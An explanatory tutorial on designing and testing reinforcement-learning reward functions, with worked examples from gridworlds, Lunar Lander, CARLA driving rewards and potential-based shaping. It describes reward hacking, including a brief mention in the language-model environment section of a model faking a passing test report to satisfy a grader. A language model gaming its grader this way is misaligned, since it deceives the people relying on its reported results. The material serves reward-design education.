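# Designing a Reward Function for a Simulated Environment and Testing It on Handcrafted Episodes

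## What a reward function does in a simulator

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, called the agent, to make sequences of decisions. After each action the agent takes in its environment, a rule called the reward function produces a number, the reward. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards actions that bring larger total rewards. A person who wants a simulated car to drive safely, or a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, has to express that goal as a calculation on quantities in the simulator. Mistakes in the calculation are common, and a full training run is a slow and expensive way to find them. A designer can catch many of them earlier by computing the reward on a few episodes written by hand.

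### The loop and the return

Training runs as a loop. The environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, the environment moves to the next state, and the agent receives a reward. In a board game, the state is the position on the board and an action is a legal move. The agent often sees only part of the state, called an observation. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a book-length overview of the field, gives the example of a robot in a maze, which may see only what is in front of it.

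Most research code implements this loop in the form that the open-source library Gymnasium made standard. As Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain in *Gymnasium* (2024), `reset` puts the environment into a starting state, and `step` carries out one action and returns the new observation and the reward. `step` computes the reward using the reward function R(s, a, s′), which takes the state, the action and the next state and returns a single number.

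One run from a starting state to an ending is an episode. The record of its states and actions is a trajectory, written τ. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. The rewards of an episode add up to its return:

$$G(\tau) = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T$$

Here T is the number of steps, r₁ is the reward for the first step, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. The environment and the policy usually both involve chance, so one policy can produce many different trajectories. Learning algorithms therefore try to maximize the expected return, J(π) = E[G(τ)], which is the average return over those trajectories, weighted by their probabilities.

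The discount factor is part of the task. In Murphy's example, an episode ends with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99. An agent that needs 15 steps collects 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and one that needs 17 collects 0.84, so discounting favours speed. The discount factor also determines how much distant rewards and penalties count. The computer scientist Brad Knox, in his lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, converts discount factors into seconds for a simulated car that makes a decision every tenth of a second. At γ = 0.9, a reward 2.19 seconds away keeps only 10% of its value. At 0.99 the reward falls to 10% at 22.9 seconds, and at 0.999 at almost four minutes. If a designer sets a heavy penalty for crashing but uses γ = 0.9, a crash ten seconds ahead counts for almost nothing, since 0.9¹⁰⁰ is about 0.00003.

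Changing the discount factor γ can change which behaviour is best. Knox describes an endless task with two loops, where the first gives rewards of +1 and then 0, and the second gives 0 and then +2. The best policy follows the first loop when γ is below 0.5 and the second when it is above 0.5. Knox advises leaving discounting out of the definition of any task that ends. The learning algorithm may still use its own discount factor, which makes training more stable but takes training further from the real objective.

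### What a simulator adds

*Position* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) defines a simulator as software that implements an environment's dynamics without real consequences, so a simulated crash damages no car. Researchers can therefore run many copies side by side, reset to any chosen state, and draw several outcomes from the same state and action. The paper warns against relying on these operations when using a simulator to study how an agent would learn in the real world, where there is one copy and no reset. That concern does not apply to checking a reward function, where the same operations are useful.

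Repetition is easy in a simulator. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) starts from the premise that learning to drive by reinforcement learning takes far more experience than anyone can safely collect on real roads. Recent driving simulators exceed hundreds of thousands of steps per second, according to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026). If each step covers a tenth of a second, 100,000 steps come to almost three hours of driving.

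A simulator also holds the complete state of its world, including quantities that a physical robot cannot measure directly, such as exact contact forces and object positions. Roboticists call these quantities privileged information, a term that *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains at length. The reward function can use this information even when the policy cannot. In *RoboStep* (2026), a study of robot rewards, the policy works from camera features and the robot's own state. The simulator's exact hinge, contact, safety and success values go only to the reward computation, the evaluation and the critic, a helper network used only during training to estimate returns.

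A designer can also replay the same scene with different actions or different friction to see what changes the outcome, as *Physical AI* (2026) describes. Handcrafted episodes depend on this, because the designer scripts two sequences of actions from one starting state, runs both, and compares the returns. The comparison applies only to the simulated world, so a result that depends on friction cannot be assumed to hold for a real material until someone has checked the simulator against measurements.

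### A reward function is a ranking

Knox recommends considering reward separately from the agent's learning process. Once the designer has fixed the reward function and the discount factor, every trajectory has a return, and once the starting states are fixed too, every policy has an expected return. These values rank trajectories and policies before any algorithm has run. A better algorithm may find policies nearer the top, but it doesn't change the ranking.

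Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, write this down formally. For two trajectories from the same starting state, A ranks at least as high as B exactly when G(A) ≥ G(B). Where chance is involved, the same rule applies to expected returns, so the reward function ranks gambles as well. They take their illustration from driving. Suppose a safe trip has a return of 10, a car that stays parked 0, and a crash −50. These three are in a sensible order. Now take a driver who completes nine trips in ten and crashes on the other:

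0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

This reward function ranks a driver who crashes on every tenth trip above a car that never leaves its parking space, because the driver scores 4 and the parked car scores 0. Knox uses the same numbers and marks this ranking as a mismatch with human judgement, even though the function ranks the individual outcomes correctly.

In Knox's sense, a reward function is aligned when it ranks outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, the same way as the people with a stake in the task do. Muslimani and colleagues treat alignment as a matter of degree. Both versions need a human ranking to compare against, and there may be several. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents, manufacturers and regulators among the people whose interests a driving reward should reflect, and the weight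 each deserves can differ by region.

The usual reward function is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current step. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2024) starts from the known result that no such function can express certain tasks. Murphy gives the example of an agent in the video game Minecraft that must shear a sheep to get wool, which is hard to confirm from a single frame. A designer can often solve this by adding a record of the past to the state.

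### Four rewards for one small grid

An exercise in Knox's lecture illustrates the ranking. An agent moves one cell at a time through a grid, the episode ends when it reaches a goal cell, and there is no discounting. The designer wants the agent to reach the goal in the shortest average time from any cell. The table gives the returns of three handcrafted episodes, each starting four cells from the goal, under three reward functions that Knox discusses and one that rewards only arrival.

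| Episode | −1 per step | +1 per step towards the goal, otherwise 0 | 0 per step towards the goal, otherwise −1 | +1 on arrival, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal (4 steps) | −4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| One step away, then to the goal (6 steps) | −6 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Back and forth for 100 steps, never arriving | −100 | 50 | −50 | 0 |

With a reward of −1 per step, the return is the negative of the travel time. Maximizing the expected return therefore minimizes the average travel time, which is exactly what the designer wants.

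A reward of +1 for each step towards the goal scores a detour above the direct route, because the agent covers the extra cell twice and one of those steps counts as progress. Pacing between two cells earns +1 every second step for as long as the episode lasts, whereas reaching the goal stops the reward. Without a time limit, an agent that maximises this reward never reaches the goal. Discounting doesn't reliably fix this. At γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44, while endless pacing from the starting cell is worth 5.26.

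A reward of −1 for every step that does not approach the goal ranks these three episodes correctly. Knox still counts it as misaligned because it penalizes wrong moves instead of time, and relies on the designer's map of the grid to decide which moves are wrong. If the goal moves, or the designer has misjudged a route around a wall, this reward will be wrong, whereas a plain −1 for every step would still be correct.

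Of the two rewards based on direction, the −1 scheme is the +1 scheme with 1 subtracted from every reward. This change turns an agent that never reaches the goal into one that goes straight to it. Knox points out that multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. But adding a constant to each step is sure to preserve the ranking only when all episodes have the same length, which they don't in most tasks with a goal or a failure state.

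### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and proxies

A reward of +1 on arrival is sparse, meaning that it is zero at almost every step. In the grid, a quick trip and a slow one earn the same total unless the designer adds discounting. An agent that has never reached the goal has also received only zeros, so it has nothing to learn from. A dense reward gives informative feedback often, which makes it easier to work out which actions led to success. Muslimani and colleagues observe that sparse rewards are simple to understand and write, but that designers use them less because current algorithms struggle with infrequent signals. However, a dense reward usually has to include an assumption about how to do the task, as the reward for steps towards the goal did, and that assumption may be wrong. A flat −1 per step is frequent but the same in every cell, so it gives no sense of direction until the agent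 has reached the goal at least once. Designers often make a sparse reward dense by adding shaping rewards, which are extra rewards meant to guide learning.

The task metric is the measure of success the designer cares about, such as average travel time or the share of trips completed safely. *Physical AI* recommends tying it to the physical outcome, such as a fully seated plug or a lid that stays closed, and warns against settling for whatever is easy to check in the simulator.

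A proxy reward stands in for the task metric and agrees with it only in some situations. For example, the number of steps towards the goal is a good measure of progress for agents that walk straight there, but a poor one once an agent learns to loiter. Knox and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that even a proxy closely correlated with good performance can backfire under strong optimisation, because the policy may sacrifice much of everything else for a small gain in the proxy.

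The result is reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. The pacing agent is a small example, even though its learning algorithm worked correctly.

### The same parts in an environment for a language model

Companies now train language models as agents in software environments, where the terms are different but the basic setup has changed little. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at AI laboratories and environment start-ups for the research group Epoch AI, describe the parts of these environments. A prompt states the task. The model can take actions such as running code, clicking buttons or searching documents. A file system or a simulated application holds the state. A grader, which may be a set of tests or another language model with a marking scheme, computes the reward. In one typical case, the state is a code repository with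 a bug, the model edits files and runs commands, and the grader checks whether the tests pass. Another environment is a copy of the Airbnb website, where the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates.

*ARISE* (2026), a paper on training such agents, describes the loop formally. At each step the model receives the history of its own actions and the environment's responses, and produces either text or a tool call. After the last step a verifier assigns one reward to the whole trajectory, and training raises the expected value of that reward. This is a sparse reward in the sense above, with the same drawback. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want a model to solve a new task in at least 2–3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128, because the algorithm has nothing to compare when every score in a batch is the same.

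In the implementation of *ClawEnvKit* (2026), the state consists of the contents of a few mock databases, which a person can fill by hand as easily as placing an agent on a grid cell. This is true even though the paper describes the state space for a model that reads emails and holds conversations as effectively infinite. The main difference from a gridworld is the prompt. A gridworld agent learns what the task is from reward alone, whereas a language model also reads a description of it, which may not match what the grader rewards. For example, a prompt may ask for a repaired program while the grader rewards a passing test report, which the model might fake.

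### The order of work

Designers commonly judge a reward function by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. Muslimani and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and tends to fit the reward to one algorithm. For language models, Barber and Denain say that writing a task costs roughly $200 to $2,000, and they cite an estimate of about $2,400 for the computing used to train on it. A reward function ranks episodes before any training, so designers can first run checks that don't require training.

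The designer first writes the reward. Knox suggests starting with the simplest set of outcomes that separates success from failure, then adjusting the weights until the ranking matches the human one. The designer then runs handcrafted episodes, each with a verdict agreed in advance, and compares the returns with the verdicts. A language-model environment should at least follow the rule in *UI-Mate* (2026), a project on agents that operate graphical interfaces, that the untouched starting state must score 0 and the completed state 1. Ghosh (2026), in *Signed RL Environments*, adds scripted cheats, which must also score 0. Before training at scale, the designer does a short pilot run to see what behavior the reward produces in practice. If the results are surprising at any stage, the designer goes back to the reward function and reruns the handcrafted episodes.

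## Turning a task into reward terms, weights and endings

A reward function is usually a sum of terms, each of which multiplies a quantity the simulator can measure, such as distance covered, by a weight. To turn a task into this sum, the designer has to decide which outcomes matter, how to measure them and how much each should count. The designer also sets the discount factor and the rules for ending an episode. A mistake in either can make a bad outcome the most rewarding one, even when every term looks sensible.

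### Rewarding outcomes, not methods

Designing a reward function starts with listing the outcomes and the people they affect. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. A jerky ride matters mainly to the passengers, while a collision may matter most to a pedestrian.

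The standard textbooks on artificial intelligence (Russell and Norvig) and reinforcement learning (Sutton and Barto) both advise designers to reward the outcome they want, not the behaviour they expect to produce it. Knox and colleagues shorten the rule to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Sutton and Barto add that knowledge about good behaviour belongs in the agent's starting policy or its initial estimates of return.

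Designers often break this rule. Of the 19 papers on driving that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 rewarded methods, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A penalty for using fuel is different, because fuel use is a real outcome. It discourages the burst of acceleration that avoids a crash, but with correct weights the penalty for crashing is far larger, so the agent accelerates. Trading one real outcome for another can leave the agent better off overall, but giving up a real outcome for lane-keeping points may just make things worse. Designers who need to reward methods to speed up learning can keep those rewards separate from the main reward, as shaping rewards.

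It also helps if the return has a plain meaning. In the grid, for example, a reward of −1 per step made the return a measure of travel time. In Knox's board game example, a win earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so the expected return is the probability of winning, and 0.63 means that the agent wins 63% of its games. By contrast, an average return of 347 that combines points for speed, lane position and smoothness doesn't show whether a car is safe.

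### Do people write better goals or better rewards?

A designer could also state a goal instead of assigning numbers. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested whether people without AI expertise are better at writing goals or rewards. A goal was a set of facts that must be true at the end. A reward was a table of scores for taking a certain action while a certain fact holds, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding a suitcase. Fifteen participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car carrying a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal and a reward that should produce the behaviour it showed. The researchers computed the best behaviour under each reward and counted the reward as correct if that behaviour matched the video.

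Participants got 17.8% of the goals right and 46.7% of the rewards. Their most common mistake with goals was to describe the method by listing facts that were true only along the way, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it puts down before the end. No plan can satisfy a goal like that, but points for an intermediate step fit more naturally into a reward table.

The gap in accuracy between goals and rewards nearly closed in one follow-up study and closed in another. When the videos marked each fact that stopped being true, five participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. When 15 participants scored only facts, not actions, both figures were 67%. In the main study, participants took about 80% longer to write rewards than goals and rated writing rewards as more demanding, and most found goals easier.

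Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The samples were small, the tasks were deterministic, the interface listed every relevant fact, and the agents could not get stuck in loops. The results suggest that novices do about equally well with either on simple tasks. They are weak evidence about tasks where an agent can loiter, have an accident or end the episode early, which is where rewards usually go wrong.

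### Measurements, units and weights

For each outcome on the list, the designer needs a quantity that the simulator can compute at every step and that adds up to the right total over the episode. Counting 1 per step adds up to travel time. For progress, Knox and colleagues consider the share of the route covered in each step:

$$\text{progress}_t = \frac{L_{t-1} - L_t}{L_0}$$

Here L is the length of route remaining, and the values for a completed trip add up to 1. This measure is flawed because it gives the same average score, 0.5, to a taxi that always stops exactly halfway and a taxi that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the taxi that sometimes cancels, since being left halfway to work is of little use.

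Other outcomes are harder to measure. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and these have no common unit. A survey could measure passengers' experience, but people report their own feelings unreliably, so whether they use the service again may be better evidence.

Once every outcome has a measure, the weights set how much each outcome counts relative to the others. If a metre of progress adds 1 point and a collision subtracts 50, one collision cancels out 50 metres of progress. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every outcome in money, so that the terms need no separate weights. Some of these monetary values already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, the figure it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death. A designer can also work out the crash penalty from the level of risk that people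 accept.

The learning algorithm may change the weights without the designer noticing. Some algorithms clip each reward to a fixed range, often −1 to 1, to keep training stable. Knox warns about a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the goal. Clipping to between −1 and 1 changes the collision penalty to −1, the same size as the reward for reaching the goal.

### Lunar Lander, term by term

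Lunar Lander is a small game researchers often use to test learning algorithms. The agent fires a main engine and two side engines to bring a spacecraft down on a landing pad. The reward has eight parts, counting each leg separately. The table is based on *lunar_lander.py*, the game's source code in Gym, the predecessor of the Gymnasium library.

| Term | Weight | How it enters the reward |
|---|---|---|
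| Distance from the pad | −100 per unit | Change since the previous step |
| Speed | −100 per unit | Change since the previous step |
| Tilt | −100 per radian | Change since the previous step |
| Left leg on the ground | +10 | Added on contact, taken back on lift-off |
| Right leg on the ground | +10 | Added on contact, taken back on lift-off |
| Main engine | −0.30 at full power | Every step |
| Side engines | −0.03 at full power | Every step |
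| Ending | +100 for coming to rest, −100 for crashing or leaving the screen sideways | Replaces the final step's reward |

The distance, speed, tilt and leg terms reward the change from one step to the next, so their sum over an episode depends only on the lander's starting and final states. In the code, the lander starts 1.41 units above the pad. At 100 points per unit, a perfect descent earns 141 points for distance, plus 20 for the legs. According to a comment in the code, a scripted landing loses about 30 points for fuel. Adding 100 points for coming to rest and subtracting the fuel gives a return of about 231, plus a little for losing the speed of the random push at the start. According to Gymnasium's documentation page *Lunar Lander*, an episode counts as a solution if it scores at least 200 points.

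The documentation's list of what happens at each step includes an increase of 10 points for each leg in contact with the ground. Read literally, this would give a lander standing on both legs 20 points per step, or 2,000 over 100 steps, but the code gives the 20 points only once. The documentation also calls the ±100 an additional reward, whereas the code replaces the last step's reward with it. Someone who rebuilt the game from its description could easily end up with a different task.

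A lander gets the +100 for coming to rest anywhere on the surface, even off the pad. If it stops half a unit to one side, at the same height as the pad, it loses 50 points for distance and finishes with about 181. That is below the 200-point threshold but still far better than the score for a crash.

The three weights of 100 have unequal effects because the game scales horizontal and vertical measurements differently. According to the conversion factors on the documentation page, the penalty for a unit of physical distance is 15 points if it is vertical and 10 if it is horizontal. For a unit of speed, the penalty is about 13 points vertically and 20 horizontally. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version for research on multiple objectives, keeps the ending, the combined changes, the main engine and the side engines as four separate numbers. Separate terms make it easier for a designer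 to see where a strange total comes from.

### The CARLA driving reward

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with realistic towns, traffic and pedestrians. *CARLA* (2017), the paper that introduced it, trained an agent to drive to a destination with this reward:

$$r = -1000\,\Delta d + 0.05\,\Delta v - 0.00002\,\Delta c - 2\,(\Delta s + \Delta o)$$

Here Δ is the change since the previous step, v is the speed in km/h, and c is the damage from collisions. s is the share of the car's footprint on the sidewalk, and o is the share in the opposite lane. The paper describes d as the distance travelled towards the goal, in kilometres, but the sign of that term makes sense only if d is the distance remaining. Each metre of progress then earns 1 point.

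All five terms measure changes, as in Lunar Lander, so the sidewalk term does not penalize time spent on the sidewalk. A car that drives fully onto the sidewalk loses 2 points and gets them back when it leaves. Without discounting, it can drive 500 metres along the sidewalk in between with no net penalty. If it is still there when the episode ends, it has lost only the equivalent of the reward for two metres of progress. To penalize time on the sidewalk, the term would have to be −2s at every step instead of −2Δs.

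On the hardest task, in the town used for training, the reinforcement learning agent averaged 0.18 km between incursions into the opposite lane, while an agent trained to imitate human and automated drivers averaged 33.4 km. The refunds may have contributed to the frequent incursions, but the reinforcement learning agent did badly in general. The paper attributes its poor performance to brittle algorithms, the difficulty of urban driving and the lack of data augmentation.

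The penalty for a collision depends on the unit of damage, which the formula does not specify. Knox and colleagues assume that damage runs from 0 to 1, so a total wreck loses 0.00002 points, as much as the car gains from a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. With that range, they calculate the returns for a one-kilometre trip as 1,003 for a success, 501 for a crash halfway and 0 for a car that stays parked. However, the CARLA paper gives no such range. It measures damage as cumulative impact and mentions a "large negative reward" for hitting pedestrians, which suggests much larger numbers. The recorded impact would have to exceed about 25 million for the halfway crash to rank below the parked car.

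People also make mistakes when they copy a formula. In the slides for Knox's lecture, the opposite-lane term has a plus sign, which would reward driving into the path of oncoming traffic, and the collision weight is ten times too small.

Other researchers using CARLA chose very different weights. *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) subtracts 200 for a collision. At every step it adds the car's speed in metres per second, and it subtracts 10 if the car exceeds the desired speed of 8 m/s. A crash therefore cancels the reward from about 25 steps at that speed. *CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios* (2020) uses a simpler scheme, with +1 for success, −1 for failure and 0.1 for each tenth of the way covered. A success returns 2 and a failure at most 0, so every success ranks above every failure. The scheme's weakness is in ranking failures.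 If a car that never moves counts as a failure, it gets −1, which is worse than the −0.5 for a crash halfway.

### Missing and redundant terms

If an outcome is missing from the sum, the reward gives the agent no direct incentive to seek or avoid it. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward for progress that doesn't account for the passengers, which can produce a car that accelerates and brakes violently. The CARLA reward has no terms for comfort, red lights or speed limits. Agents in the CARLA experiment were deliberately allowed to ignore lights and limits, so it didn't need terms for them, but their absence would matter to anyone who reused the reward for ordinary driving.

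Redundant terms count the same outcome more than once. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills, the agent is penalised twice for a dented bumper. Deleting either term would remove other penalties too, because the collision term also covers injuries and the repair term also covers everyday wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision term into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects and damage to the car, then dropping the part that the repair term already covers.

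*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that collision penalties, speed control and deviation from the lane centre are among the most common reward terms in CARLA research. It also lists a small bonus for every step without a collision. This bonus is redundant if there is already a collision penalty, and a car also receives it while parked.

### Weighted sums and all-or-nothing rewards

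In a weighted sum, a good result on one term can make up for a bad result on another. For example, a designer might give 10 points for arriving, 10 for avoiding collisions and 5 for obeying traffic lights. An all-or-nothing reward for the same task gives 1 if all three requirements are met and 0 otherwise.

| Episode | Weighted sum | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely and lawfully | 25 | 1 |
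| Arrives after hitting another car | 15 | 0 |
| Stays parked | 15 | 0 |
| Crashes halfway, obeying the lights | 5 | 0 |

The weighted sum gives a trip with a collision the same score as staying parked, because the points for arriving cancel the points lost in the collision. A larger weight on collisions would fix this case. But if another term, such as points for distance, can grow without limit, a long enough trip will outweigh any fixed penalty.

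The all-or-nothing reward allows no such trade, but it scores a parked car and a wrecked one the same, so an agent that cannot yet complete the trip has no reason to avoid crashing. Subramani and colleagues prove a general version of this limit for objectives written as logical formulas that are either true or false of a whole episode. In a world without chance, such a formula cannot strictly rank three fixed behaviours, because at least two must tie. A designer also cannot use an all-or-nothing reward to specify that 95% reliability is good enough, because the expected return keeps rising with the probability of success.

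Designers can combine the two approaches. For example, the reward might be 0 if the car hits anything or fails to arrive, and otherwise 1 plus a small bonus for speed. A car that stays parked and a car that crashes would still both get 0, so distinguishing them requires a separate crash penalty.

### Endings that pay

The rules for ending an episode determine how many rewards the agent collects. Suppose a robot receives −1 per step, and the episode ends when it reaches a goal ten steps away or falls into a pit two steps away. Reaching the goal returns −10 and falling into the pit returns −2, so the policy with the highest return is to go straight into the pit.

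The designer could add a penalty for falling. From this starting position, any penalty above 8 makes reaching the goal return more than falling into the pit, though a robot that starts further away needs a larger penalty. The designer should also consider a robot that stands still. If the simulator stops after 100 steps, standing still returns −100, while a fall with a penalty of 20 returns −22. Most owners of a robot would want standing still to rank above falling, which requires a penalty above 98.

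As the grid example showed, adding a constant to every reward can change the ranking too. With a constant c, the return of an episode with T steps becomes

$$G' = G + cT$$

Adding a constant c to every reward favours longer episodes if c is positive and shorter ones if it is negative, unless every episode has the same length. In the pit example with no penalty for falling, adding 2 to every reward makes the returns 2 for the pit, 10 for the goal and 100 for standing still. The robot no longer jumps into the pit, but it now stands still instead of going to the goal. In a task that never ends, where discounting keeps the total finite, the ranking of policies stays the same because each gains the same c/(1 − γ). One of the driving rewards in Knox and colleagues' review gives 1 point at every step, which is harmless because that task has no ending.

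The conditions that end an episode may also differ between training and testing. In the CARLA experiments, a collision ended the episode during training but not during testing. An agent that crashed in training therefore lost all the progress it could still have made, whatever the weight on the collision term. Readers often can't check details like these. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, endings and step length.

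### Time limits

An episode may also stop at a time limit, while the car is still on the road and would have continued its trip. This differs from a true ending, such as a crash or an arrival, after which there is no more reward to gain or lose.

The distinction between a true ending and a time limit matters because many learning algorithms estimate the return still to come from each state. After a true ending, that return is 0. When an episode stops at a time limit, Knox advises including the estimated value of the last state, discounted as usual. Suppose an agent receiving −1 per step is five steps from the goal when the simulator stops. Without discounting, its last action should be valued at −1 − 5 = −6. An algorithm that treats the time limit as a true ending records −1 instead and overestimates the position's value.

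Gymnasium therefore reports the two kinds of stop separately. Lunar Lander's own code ends the episode when the craft crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest, while a wrapper around the game enforces the time limit. When a deadline is part of the task, such as delivering a parcel within ten minutes, reaching it is a true ending. The agent then needs to observe the time remaining, because how good it is to be at a particular street corner can depend on how much time is left.

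### Discount traps

Even a large reward at the end of an episode can be too far away to matter. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 at step 500 is worth

$$100 \times 0.99^{499} \approx 0.66$$

at the start. An agent that maximises the discounted return would rather take a single point on its first step. Raising γ to 0.999 brings the distant reward back up to about 61. Another option is to have the agent decide less often. If each decision covers five steps, the reward arrives at decision 100 and is worth about 37 at γ = 0.99. One of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed keeps each action for four frames and discounts once per decision.

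Discounting also limits the total penalty for a long delay. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of −1 per step adds up to only −100 even if it continues forever. If finishing the task requires taking a single immediate penalty of −150, such as for driving through a toll gate, and brings no reward of its own, the agent gets a higher return by wandering indefinitely.

Knox advises leaving discounting out of the definition of tasks that end. This avoids both problems in theory, but they come back if the learning algorithm uses a low discount factor of its own. Another of the driving papers combined a penalty of 100 for hitting a pedestrian with γ = 0.9, which is so low that a crash a few seconds ahead barely counts.

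## Adding guidance without changing the task

Shaping rewards can shorten training when the task reward is sparse, but they can also change the task. One form of shaping provably preserves the ranking of policies.

### Why sparse rewards are hard to learn from

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) uses a grid of 25 by 25 cells, with the start and goal in opposite corners. The shortest route takes 48 moves. After 250 random moves, an agent is typically only about 16 cells from its starting corner. If the only reward is +1 at the goal, the agent may go through a great many episodes without receiving any reward.

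Even when an agent receives feedback, it has to work out which action caused it. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a Danish magazine article, describes an agent that learned to balance a simulated bicycle. Its only feedback was a punishment for falling over. The agent might turn the handlebars slightly one way, then the other, then back, and fall without knowing which turn was the mistake. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. On average, agents fell about 500 times before they could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

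Randløv attributes this slow learning partly to the sparse feedback, but also sees an advantage in it. The designer only has to know which states are good or bad, so the agent can find solutions that no person knows. Her example is a backgammon program that played more than a million games against itself. It handled one opening position differently from the experts, and later analysis showed that its choice was better.

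Reward shaping gives the agent useful feedback sooner. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) cites an analysis based on the reward horizon, the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When the horizon is short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region rather than the whole environment.

Knox and colleagues warn that a designer may see training speed up without realising that the best policy under the new reward is worse at the task. They cite a racing agent rewarded for staying near the centre of the track. Its developers reported that the cars did not take the best line, partly because they always tried to return to the centre.

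### The bicycle that rode in circles

After balancing, the next problem was to ride to a goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. They pointed out that the agent earned reward by circling, and that circles of a certain size are also physically very stable on a bicycle.

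The flaw is the same as in the grid example, where a reward for each step towards the goal encouraged the agent to pace between two cells. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle is rewarded for coming about 60 metres closer to the goal on every lap and is not penalised for then moving the same distance away.

Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the problem with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last one. The agent loses 1 point for each move along the row and gains 100 for the final move into the goal. To speed the agent up, the designer adds 3 points for every move to the right. Moving right then gains 2 points and moving left loses 1, so each trip back and forth gains 1 point. Without discounting, the agent scores higher by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

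### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs of this sort to shaping rewards that lack a particular form. In that form, the designer first gives every state a number Φ(s), the potential, which is higher for more promising states. At each step the agent then receives, on top of the task reward,

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

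where s is the old state, s′ the new one and γ the discount factor of the learning problem. A move to a more promising state usually earns points, and the reverse move takes them back.

The effect on the return comes from adding up these terms. Over three steps, from state s₀ to s₃, the discounted sum is

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big]$$

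The terms in Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. The same happens over any number of steps T:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k F(s_k, s_{k+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

This is a telescoping sum, in which the potentials of the states between the first and last cancel. If γ = 1 and the agent returns to where it began, the sum is Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₀) = 0, so a closed loop earns nothing. A bonus for approach alone has no negative terms to cancel the positive ones, so its total grows with every lap.

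Klassen fixes the row example by giving the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. A move right still earns a reward of 2, but a move left now earns −4. The table gives the returns for three episodes that start at the left end.

| Episode | Task reward only | +3 for each move right | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
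| One trip back and forth, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Fifty trips back and forth, then the goal | −3 | 156 | 6 |

Potential-based shaping adds 9 to every episode and leaves the order unchanged. The one-sided bonus reverses the order.

With γ below 1, an agent can earn shaping rewards for standing still. If γ = 0.9 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal, an agent that stands still 10 metres away receives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 point on every step, for a discounted total of 10 over an endless episode. An agent that walks to the goal, where the potential is 0, also collects a discounted total of 10. Bahrpeyma makes the general point that steps around a loop may earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

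### What the theorem guarantees

When the final term γᵀΦ(s_T) is zero, shaping changes the return of every trajectory from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). The change is also the same for averages over trajectories, so chance in the environment makes no difference. Every policy keeps its place in the ranking, which means that the best policy is still the best and a nearly optimal one is still nearly optimal. For the value of taking action a in state s, which researchers write as Q, the result is

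$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

All actions available in a state lose the same amount, so the best one remains the best.

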